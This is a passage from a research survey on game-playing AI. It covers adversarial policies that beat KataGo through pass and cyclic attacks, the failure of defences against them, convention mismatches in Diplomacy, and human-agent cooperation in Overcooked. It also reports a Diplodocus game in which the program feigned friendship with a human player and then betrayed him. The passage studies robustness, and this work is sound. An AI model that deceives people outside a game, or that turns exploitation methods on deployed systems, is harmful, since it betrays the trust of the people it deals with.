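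How much the new method improves on the old one depends on when the opponent makes mistakes. In Leduc hold'em, one artificial opponent never bet in the first round, then bet in the second but folded once it could no longer raise. The new method won 4.2 a hand against this opponent, while the old one won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the new method averaged 2.54 and the old one 2.48.

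The short lists create a new risk. If the opponent's list lacks the strategy that would hurt the program most, the program's estimate of its possible losses will be too low. With lists of only two strategies in Leduc, the program could not find an unexploitable policy even when set to maximum caution. The tests used only artificial opponents, with no people or strong programs.

Another approach, from Ganzfried and Sandholm, lets a program exploit its opponent only when its gains from the opponent's earlier mistakes cover the possible loss. This rule never allows exploitation in rock-paper-scissors, because every move does equally well against random play, so none counts as a mistake. It also needs an exact equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) adapts the rule to approximate equilibria, but guarantees only that the program will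 do no worse on average than its starting policy could in the worst case. That guarantee is weak for a program like Slumbot, which can lose 1,774 a hand.

### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who plays perfectly for their own benefit also does the program as much harm as possible. An equilibrium policy therefore protects against both self-interested and malicious opponents. In other games, these opponents may play differently, and a policy that works well against one may work badly against the other.

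*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of chicken as an example. Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. Against an opponent who always drives straight, a driver using the same policy averages −1.9. A driver who always swerves never gets less than −1, but has no chance of getting 1.

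The game has two more equilibria, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, they crash, even though both are rational, mean no harm and understand the rules. Two programs from different developers could end up in the same position.

In Ganzfried's *safe equilibrium*, the other driver tries to do harm with probability ε and otherwise responds in their own interest. If ε is at most 10%, swerving 90% of the time is still suitable. Above 10%, the other driver goes straight often enough that it is better always to swerve. A designer who has a model of the opponent can use that model in place of the harmful behaviour, which extends restricted Nash responses to games that are not zero-sum. But the equilibrium is hard to compute in general, and the designer has to know what the other player wants. The rules of a zero-sum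 game determine this, but a machine's goals in a negotiation may be unknown.

In games with more than two players, a player's opponents may also cooperate against that player. Brown and Sandholm note that this kind of collusion is impossible in two-player poker. The professionals who lost to Pluribus were paid according to their individual results, so we can infer little from its record about how it would do against machines that cooperate.

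## Go programs that beat professionals and lose to a weak attacker

Local best response, the attacker that exposed weaknesses in strong poker programs, depends on a calculation specific to poker. In most other large games, researchers have to train an attacker by trial and error. The result is called an *adversarial policy*. It is trained only to beat one fixed program and may be weak against other opponents. It resembles a chess program tuned to human opponents, except that it is tuned to a single machine.

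The best-known target is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The attackers are programs trained to attack it, but people have also copied the attack and played against these programs.

### Robots that fall over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) first tried the idea on simulated robots, in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The programs under attack, called *victims*, had learned by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, against a victim that was no longer learning. The attacker could observe what the victim did but had no access to the victim's network.

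A normal blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without contact.

A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone did not explain the attacker's success. The attacker had found particular positions that disrupted the runner's control of its own body when the runner saw them. To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games when the runner couldn't see it.

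The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse against two other victims than the best normal opponent did. The attacker did worse still when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joint positions to manipulate.

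An obvious defence is to train the victim further against the attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate in the running game from 87% to about 10%, but a runner that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new attackers lay down where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to real blocking.

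### How to train an attacker against KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger program might not have had such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing itself and, like Leela in chess, combines a neural network with a tree search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is stronger than any person when its search uses more than 128 visits per move.

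The attacker has to follow the rules of Go, but it can run KataGo's network on any position. It can't read the network's internal weights, and KataGo doesn't learn during the attack. The training works as follows:

1. Start with a small network that plays at random. Have it play against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and let it learn only from its own moves.
2. When the attacker looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program would use its own network for both sides.
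3. Begin with early, weak versions of KataGo, and switch to a stronger one whenever the attacker wins often enough. After it beats the newest version without search, give KataGo more and more search.

The second step gives the attacker an exact model of the opponent, which designers of human-tuned programs never have. The model is exact only when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, the model underestimates how well KataGo will reply, but the attack still worked.

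### The pass attack

The first attacker won through a quirk of scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, typically estimated that it was more than 130 points ahead, and passed. The attacker then passed too and won, because the computer rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way, after training that used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

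Two people would normally agree that the scattered stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting, so KataGo would have won. But KataGo had trained with the computer rules, so passing was still an error. The attack was easy to stop. It failed completely once KataGo used 32 visits of search per move, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games after Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against passing too early.

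They then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. The new attacker found the *cyclic attack*, which matters more because it wins by capturing stones, works under any normal scoring rules, and succeeds even when KataGo searches deeply.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones.

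A group is *alive* if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone on either point would have no liberties, and the rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. A group is *dead* if its owner can't save it, even if its stones stay on the board until the end.

The cyclic attack begins with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, leaving it fewer and fewer liberties. KataGo could save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last liberty, captures the whole ring and takes a decisive lead.

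In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker started its small group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most lost games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% almost throughout, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

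More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, given the small number of games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win and had it search each one for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

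The attacker searched only 600 visits per move, and searching more did not help it. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, or 10% by a later estimate. An earlier version, with roughly half as much training, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Against other programs and against people

Wang and colleagues tried the same attacker, without further training, on two other Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

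A person used the attack against other programs much more successfully than the program that discovered it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the study's authors, learned the attack from records of the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. The bot was a version of KataGo set up by somebody else. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. Pelrine could adapt the general idea to each opponent, which probably explains the better results.

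Although the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it is a poor Go player. A novice among the authors beat it. On KGS, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly that of a beginner who knows the basics.

One weakness in this comparison is that the attacker used KataGo's network to predict people's moves as well as KataGo's, so it had a bad model of its human opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attack didn't even transfer well between versions of KataGo. As the attacker learned to beat newer versions, it began to lose more often to an early, weak one. Their analysis suggests that this early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save the threatened group.

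The attacker tuned its play to one machine, and most of what it learned was useless or harmful against people. This reverses the usual case, in which a strategy tuned to people fails against machines. The attack is also an extreme case of the risk that Czarnecki and colleagues saw in training an algorithm only to beat certain opponents. Their spinning top is narrow at the highest level of skill. That may be true among programs that all try to play well, but KataGo still lost to a program that didn't try to.

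### Training against known attacks

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. He selected and edited many of these positions by hand. By May 2023, a new version that used search won all 400 games against the original attacker.

The protection did not last. After further training against the improved versions, the attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. But its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so even an attack on the same basic weakness has to fit a particular version closely.

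Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and added two others. For each defended program, they trained fresh attackers, mostly by starting from an existing attacker and training it further. These are the results for the most successful attackers at high levels of search:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's total training, relative to the victim's |
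|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated adversarial training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New network architecture | – | 78% | 467% |

The first two rows show one exchange in detail. Tseng and colleagues found a new cyclic attack against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and an unrelated *gift attack* in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo would normally capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

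Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained an earlier attacker further, with less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker used a bigger, longer ring and won 75% of its games.

For the second defence, the researchers automated this exchange. A copy of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When it stopped improving, they trained the attacker against it, then repeated the cycle nine times. At 16 or more visits per move, each new version of KataGo could usually beat every attacker it had faced in training. But the ninth and last attacker, which the final version had not trained against, still won 42% of games against it, even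 when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

A separate attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, after only 5% as much training. At 4,096 visits, it won 4%. The repeated training therefore made some attacks harder, but it also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

All nine attackers in the series used rings and differed mainly in the size, position and shape of the group of stones inside. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop the others, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time. KataGo learned in training to handle the particular rings it met, but not rings in general.

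A defence that stops old attacks may therefore not stop new ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of attack, which alters what a program observes instead of playing against it. The study ran 432 attackers against six defences and identified the strongest 5% against each. These six groups overlapped little, so a fair test has to tune attackers to each defence separately.

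In the repeated training, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. It searches for situations where a program does badly and trains no attacker. MADRID could help find weak spots, but an opponent can exploit a weak position only by steering the game into it. Wang and colleagues, for example, built a position by hand that is unlike any that would normally arise in a game. Black has a simple winning plan, but KataGo, playing both sides, still loses as Black 40% of the time.

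### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

Wang and colleagues report Wu's explanation that KataGo counts the same liberties more than once. Its network is *convolutional*, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and information about a group's liberties has to spread step by step along its stones. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round to where it started. The network may have no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties, which makes the ring look very safe.

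An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They took positions with a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, without changing who was ahead, the best move or the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. Inside the network, the biggest differences were in a few parts of the 26th layer, and Wu's training on ring positions changed the same parts. This is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

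For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design was to blame by replacing it with a *vision transformer*, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

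Training the attacker took more than four times as much computing power in total as training the transformer program, partly because that program had trained only briefly. The attacker's additional training alone took almost three quarters as much as the program's entire training. The result therefore shows that the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network, but it doesn't show that the weakness is equally easy to exploit in both designs.

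The architecture may still affect how bad the error is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks on 24 of the attacker's games against KataGo. A network with both convolutional and transformer layers was significantly better than a purely convolutional one at judging which stones in the rings would survive. Tseng and colleagues describe this mixed design as more robust but still vulnerable.

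They suspect self-play is the underlying cause. A program that only meets opponents with its own strength and habits may settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games but fails on rings, which rarely come up. More self-play didn't solve the problem in their experiments. As the transformer program got stronger, the original attacker won more often against it, and the same happened with a small convolutional program they trained for comparison.

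They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, but they didn't test either. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and the project began releasing larger networks that month, so these results may not hold for current versions.

### Did tuning to people cause the weakness?

The attacks on KataGo are not evidence that tuning a program to human opponents causes this kind of weakness, because nobody designed KataGo to exploit human mistakes. Its training did have an indirect link to human play, since about 14% of its self-play games start from special positions, partly to make it better at analysing people's games. But the transformer program trained without those positions and had the same weakness.

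The attacks on KataGo show that a program can beat professionals and hold its own against its copies, yet lose easily to an opponent trained against it. KataGo's strategy was clearly far from an equilibrium, but this didn't show in its record because neither people nor its copies had played in a way that exposed the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before they did.

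An ordinary machine opponent probably wouldn't have found the cyclic attack either. Wang and colleagues tried several simple, strange strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well once KataGo used even 4 visits of search per move. The cyclic attacker needed about a million training games. The main risk to a frozen program comes from an opponent who can practise against a copy of it, and then from everyone who learns the attack from that opponent.

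Researchers have also trained exploiters against a Diplomacy agent, but the method needs more care in cooperative games. An attacker whose only goal is a low shared score can sabotage the task without revealing its partner's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a way to train attackers that find weaknesses in fixed partners without sabotage.

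A program tuned to people could have blind spots like KataGo's as well as weaknesses that come from the tuning, such as setting traps that a good opponent can refute. Researchers could separate the two by giving attackers the same amount of training against tuned and untuned versions of the same program. Leela would be a good candidate because its odds networks began as ordinary ones. If attackers beat both versions about equally often in ordinary chess, the tuning would have made the program little more vulnerable.

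## Diplomacy: why skill with one population fails in another

In Diplomacy, a strong program can do badly against opponents that have never trained against it, simply because they cooperate in different ways. By contrast, the attacker that beat KataGo needed about a million training games against it. Researchers have measured this effect in Diplomacy mostly with programs, some of which learned from human games and some only from self-play, though a few tests included people.

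### Rules and scoring

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and anyone who gets 18 centres wins. On every turn, the players secretly write their orders and then reveal them at the same time. In the original game, they negotiate before each turn. Researchers often use *no-press* Diplomacy instead, in which players can't send messages and can show their intentions only through their moves.

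A winner gets the full score. If the survivors agree to a draw, researchers usually divide the score by the *sum-of-squares* rule, which gives player i, who holds Cᵢ centres,

Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ².

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%. In a typical test, one copy of a program plays against six copies of another. If the two programs are equally strong and cooperate equally well with each other, the single copy should score about 14.3%.

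### Two ways to take Burgundy

All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes the province. But Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseilles, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

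A support order must match the move it supports exactly. Suppose France holds Burgundy, and Germany and Italy each have an army next to it. Both would rather see the other take Burgundy than leave France there. These are the possible results:

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports a German attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks** | Both attacks fail | Germany takes Burgundy |
| **Germany supports an Italian attack** | Italy takes Burgundy | Nobody moves |

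Germany attacking with Italian support is an equilibrium, and so is Italy attacking with German support. In either case, a player who changes orders alone makes the attack fail. A group of players could settle on either convention and do well. But if a German player from a group where Italy attacks meets an Italian player from a group where Germany attacks, both will give support and neither will attack. Without messages, they can't agree beforehand on who should attack.

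Similar choices come up throughout a game, such as which region two allies should attack first.

### SearchBot and DORA

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built a program called SearchBot. They first trained a network, which they called the blueprint, to imitate the players in 46,148 games from a Diplomacy website. On each turn, SearchBot starts with the actions to which the blueprint assigns the highest probability for each player and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint from the next turn on. In 116 anonymous games against people online, its average score was 26.6%, nearly twice the human average, and it ranked 17th of 901 players.

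Bakhtin and colleagues built DORA in 2021 without any human games. Its two networks start out random and improve through self-play. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

1. The first network proposes actions for every player, and the program keeps up to 50 of the likeliest for each.
2. The second network estimates what each player's final score would be after different combinations of these actions. The program uses the estimates to calculate an approximate equilibrium for the turn.
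3. The program makes small changes to the best actions, such as giving new orders to the units around one place on the map. If a changed action does better against the equilibrium, the program adds it to the list and recalculates.
4. The program usually plays an action from the equilibrium. Both networks then train on the results of the calculation, which improves their later proposals and estimates.

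The program needs the third step because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. In one position, Austria had more than 4 million possible actions, and only two of them could force out a French army and cut off its retreat to the east. Human players quickly saw this, but an earlier version of the program missed both actions.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program in much the same way but started it from networks that had learned from human games. The human-imitation network continued to propose the actions in its training games. The table shows how one copy of each program scored against six copies of another:

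| Single program | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single DORA among SearchBots scored below the par of 14.3%, and so did a single SearchBot among DORAs. If one program were simply stronger, it should have scored above par among copies of the other. DORA's shortfall among SearchBots was modest, about twice the standard error. The mismatch is much clearer between DORA and the human-started program, which each scored less than a quarter of par among copies of the other, even though the human-started program had scored two and a half times par among SearchBots.

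DORA did better against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program that imitates people without looking ahead. DORA scored 22.8%, while SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. Greater skill can therefore make up for unfamiliar conventions if the opponents are weak enough.

### Two machines can be strangers too

Machine styles of play can also be incompatible with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time, changing only the random numbers used in training. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% among six from the first. Both programs had learned by the same method, without any human influence, so a designer cannot prepare for machines as a single population.

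A single program playing against six copies of another is at a disadvantage because the copies share conventions and can support each other's attacks, while the outsider has no compatible partner. The copies don't need to recognise the outsider or intend to gang up on it. At a table with several kinds of player, the outsider might find an ally.

Anthony and colleagues obtained very different results with programs that started from human play. Three of their methods improved an imitation network by repeatedly training it on approximate best responses to its own earlier play. When a single program from one run played against programs from another run of the same method, it scored between 12.7% and 14.4% on average, close to par. The scoring was slightly different in that survivors shared a draw equally. It probably helped that the runs had a common starting point and that some or all of them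 kept drawing on actions from the original imitation network.

A program that starts from human play can also become less effective with human-like players as it trains against copies of itself. One such program, by Bakhtin and colleagues, scored 36.3% among the human-like SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. When they also let self-play change the proposed actions, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

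### With only two players

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested DORA on a version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria. The map and rules are the same, but one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither needs an ally and conventions matter much less.

Five leading players of this version, ranked between 1st and 29th on a Diplomacy website, played 26 games against DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA chooses at random among several good actions, so it may happen to pick the one that works best against the opponent's orders. To correct for this, the researchers compared its choice each turn with the average of the choices it might have made, and subtracted the difference from the result.

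So the same learning method that produced a below-par player among SearchBots produced one that beat top humans.

DORA was still easy for a machine to exploit. The researchers copied its networks and kept training the copy to learn a best response to DORA, which they held fixed. This exploiter won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA looked for additional actions during play. As with KataGo, success against people was no evidence that the program was close to an equilibrium.

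Tests of SearchBot in the seven-player game showed a similar difference between human and machine attackers. The players who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention tried to exploit it over 35 games, each played alone against six copies. They averaged 5.7%, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the blueprint. Gray and colleagues then trained programs to exploit a faster imitation of SearchBot, and the best scored at least 42%. SearchBot itself is stronger than the imitation and probably harder to exploit.

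### A best response to imitated people

Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which is closer to the fitted strategies in poker. BRBot assumes that the other six players will follow the blueprint and chooses the action that earns the most against them. SearchBot instead allows that the others may also choose their actions carefully on the current turn.

| Single program | Among six blueprints | Among six copies of the other program |
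|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 17.2% |

BRBot was better than SearchBot at beating the blueprint, a model that imitates people, but SearchBot won when the two were compared directly. That comparison tests how a strategy fitted to a human model does against a different machine.

The fitted strategy lost much less here than in poker. SearchBot would score 14.3% against six copies of itself. BRBot scored about 3 points less than that against six SearchBots, but it gained nearly 17 points against the blueprint. If every table had either six blueprints or six SearchBots, BRBot would be the better choice if more than about one table in six had blueprints. In the rock-paper-scissors and Goofspiel examples, fitted strategies needed close to 80% of opponents to match the model, but in those calculations all the other opponents were worst-case. SearchBot had no training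 against BRBot. BRBot also considers only actions that the blueprint finds likely, which probably keeps its play from being too strange.

BRBot would probably gain less than the 17 points against people. Imitation programs tend to play worse than the people they imitate, so BRBot can profit from mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

### A penalty for departing from human play

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tried to combine the strength of self-play with human conventions. They added a penalty to the goal that each player pursues in training. Player i maximises

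uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the expected score. The policy τᵢ, called the anchor, comes from a network trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from the anchor:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it becomes large if the program often takes actions that people rarely take.

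The weight λ sets the price of departing from human play. If λ is zero, the player cares only about the score, and if λ is very large, the player imitates people. (In the quantal-response formula, a larger λ had the opposite effect and made a player more sensitive to payoffs.) If action a has an expected score of Q(a), the best compromise is to choose it with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

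Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, but B is worth 5 percentage points more. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, the share rises to 94%.

The penalty also helps a player choose between conventions. Suppose an attack on Burgundy by Germany and one by Italy have the same expected score for the player, but people nearly always let Germany attack. Ordinary self-play could settle on the Italian attack by chance, whereas the penalty leads the player to follow the human convention.

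The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have different values of λ, so that some stick closely to human habits and others depart from them when they can gain by it. Diplodocus itself plays with a λ of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a higher value makes its opening more human-like. After that, it is nearly free to choose whatever scores best against players who mostly behave like people. This is a more cautious version of a best response to a human model, because the modelled players are less likely to make large mistakes.

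### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The High version had trained with a stronger minimum penalty than the Low version. They also entered a newly trained version of DORA and a new BRBot, which had learned a best response to the human model over whole games rather than one turn at a time. Each of the four programs played 50 games, each with six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

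| Program | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings of the people and programs that played at least five games. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best people. DORA was well behind the other three programs. Training without human data had made it roughly an average player in this tournament, while a related method that used human data produced programs that scored twice as much.

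Three experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which program had played them. One wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do". When playing Turkey, for example, it repeatedly acted as if Russia would not attack. Another found that BRBot sometimes supported the moves people actually made, but more often gave support orders that made no sense. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

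### Would Diplodocus cope with machines?

A program built from human games can do very well against machines that play weakly. SearchBot averaged 69.3% in 25 games against six copies of Albert, then the best program with hand-written rules.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested Diplodocus against programs before the tournament. The Low version averaged 29% and the High version 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. All eight programs in the opponent pool were based on imitation of people, so this did not test Diplodocus against unfamiliar conventions. These four programs finished in almost the same order in the tournament, which suggests that imitation-based programs are reasonable stand-ins for people.

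In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play no-press Diplomacy and tested it against a pool of opponents that included DORA and Cicero. The model's training targets included a similar penalty for departing from human play. Cicero, a Meta program that can negotiate in English, was also trained with such a penalty. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league where players could send messages.

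Xu and colleagues again had one program play against six copies of another, drawn at random from the pool. DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. A human-started program without the penalty averaged 6.6%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. Human-regularised programs can therefore do well in a mixed group of machines. But DORA was the only program that had learned entirely without human games, and an average over several opponents can hide a very poor result against one. The programs also played without looking ahead, whereas DORA normally looks ahead on every turn.

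Diplodocus would probably do badly among six DORAs. The human-started program scored only 3.2% against them. Although it had no explicit penalty, it had kept enough of the human conventions to do very well among SearchBots. Diplodocus's calculations also assume human-like opponents. Its low λ lets it abandon a human convention, but it would have no reason to do so while it predicted that the others would follow it.

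However, the penalty may help machines cooperate with each other if their developers all use it. Two DORA runs developed incompatible habits because nothing tied them to the same equilibrium, and human play could serve as a common reference point. Anthony and colleagues' separate runs got near-par results with each other, which fits this idea, though their programs used human starting points and human-like candidate actions rather than this penalty.

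Some of Diplodocus's successful plans also depend on how people judge a position. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports observations by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. Germany normally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it often built mostly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, which left its border with France weak. Most people playing France did not attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. A program playing France might calculate that the border was open, and attack.

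In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which people would normally treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that didn't need support. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and started to cooperate, but Diplodocus attacked as soon as Zijlstra left Austria slightly exposed. The trick works only on a player who reads useless support orders as friendly. A program that had learned a different convention might ignore them and keep defending against Italy.

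## Cooperative agents trained with machines and paired with people

In a fully cooperative game, both players get the same score, so a program can't make up for unfamiliar conventions by profiting from rivals' mistakes, as it can in Diplomacy. A program that has practised only with machines should therefore have the most trouble with people in fully cooperative games.

Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Some experiments paired programs with people, while others used models of human players or unfamiliar programs in place of people.

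### The kitchen game

Carroll and colleagues built this version to test how well agents trained with machines cooperate with people. The kitchen is a small grid. At each step, a player can move one square, stay still, or use whatever is in front of them. To make soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

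There are five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for a different part of the job |
| Coordination Ring | The players collide unless they go round the same way |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round it |

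For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between people, divided them into two sets and trained a model of human play on each set. They used one model to train agents and kept the other, called the proxy, for testing.

The study compared three main kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that trained with each other, with altered copies of the best regularly replacing the worst. The third, the human-trained agent, usually began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the training model. Without the initial self-play, it often never learned to cook well and left the work to its partner.

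The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves. Their scores fell so far with the proxy that they struggled to match a program that imitated people. The human-trained agent did much better.

Much of the self-play agents' drop in score came from poor coordination rather than from the proxy's limited cooking skill. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy, and it scored well above the self-play agents with the same partner.

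Some failures were easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It waited for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually allowed for only one direction of travel in each part of the task. If a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

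### Why the effect was weaker with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The human-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

The result also depended on which games they counted. They left out 41 games, some because the recording was faulty and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

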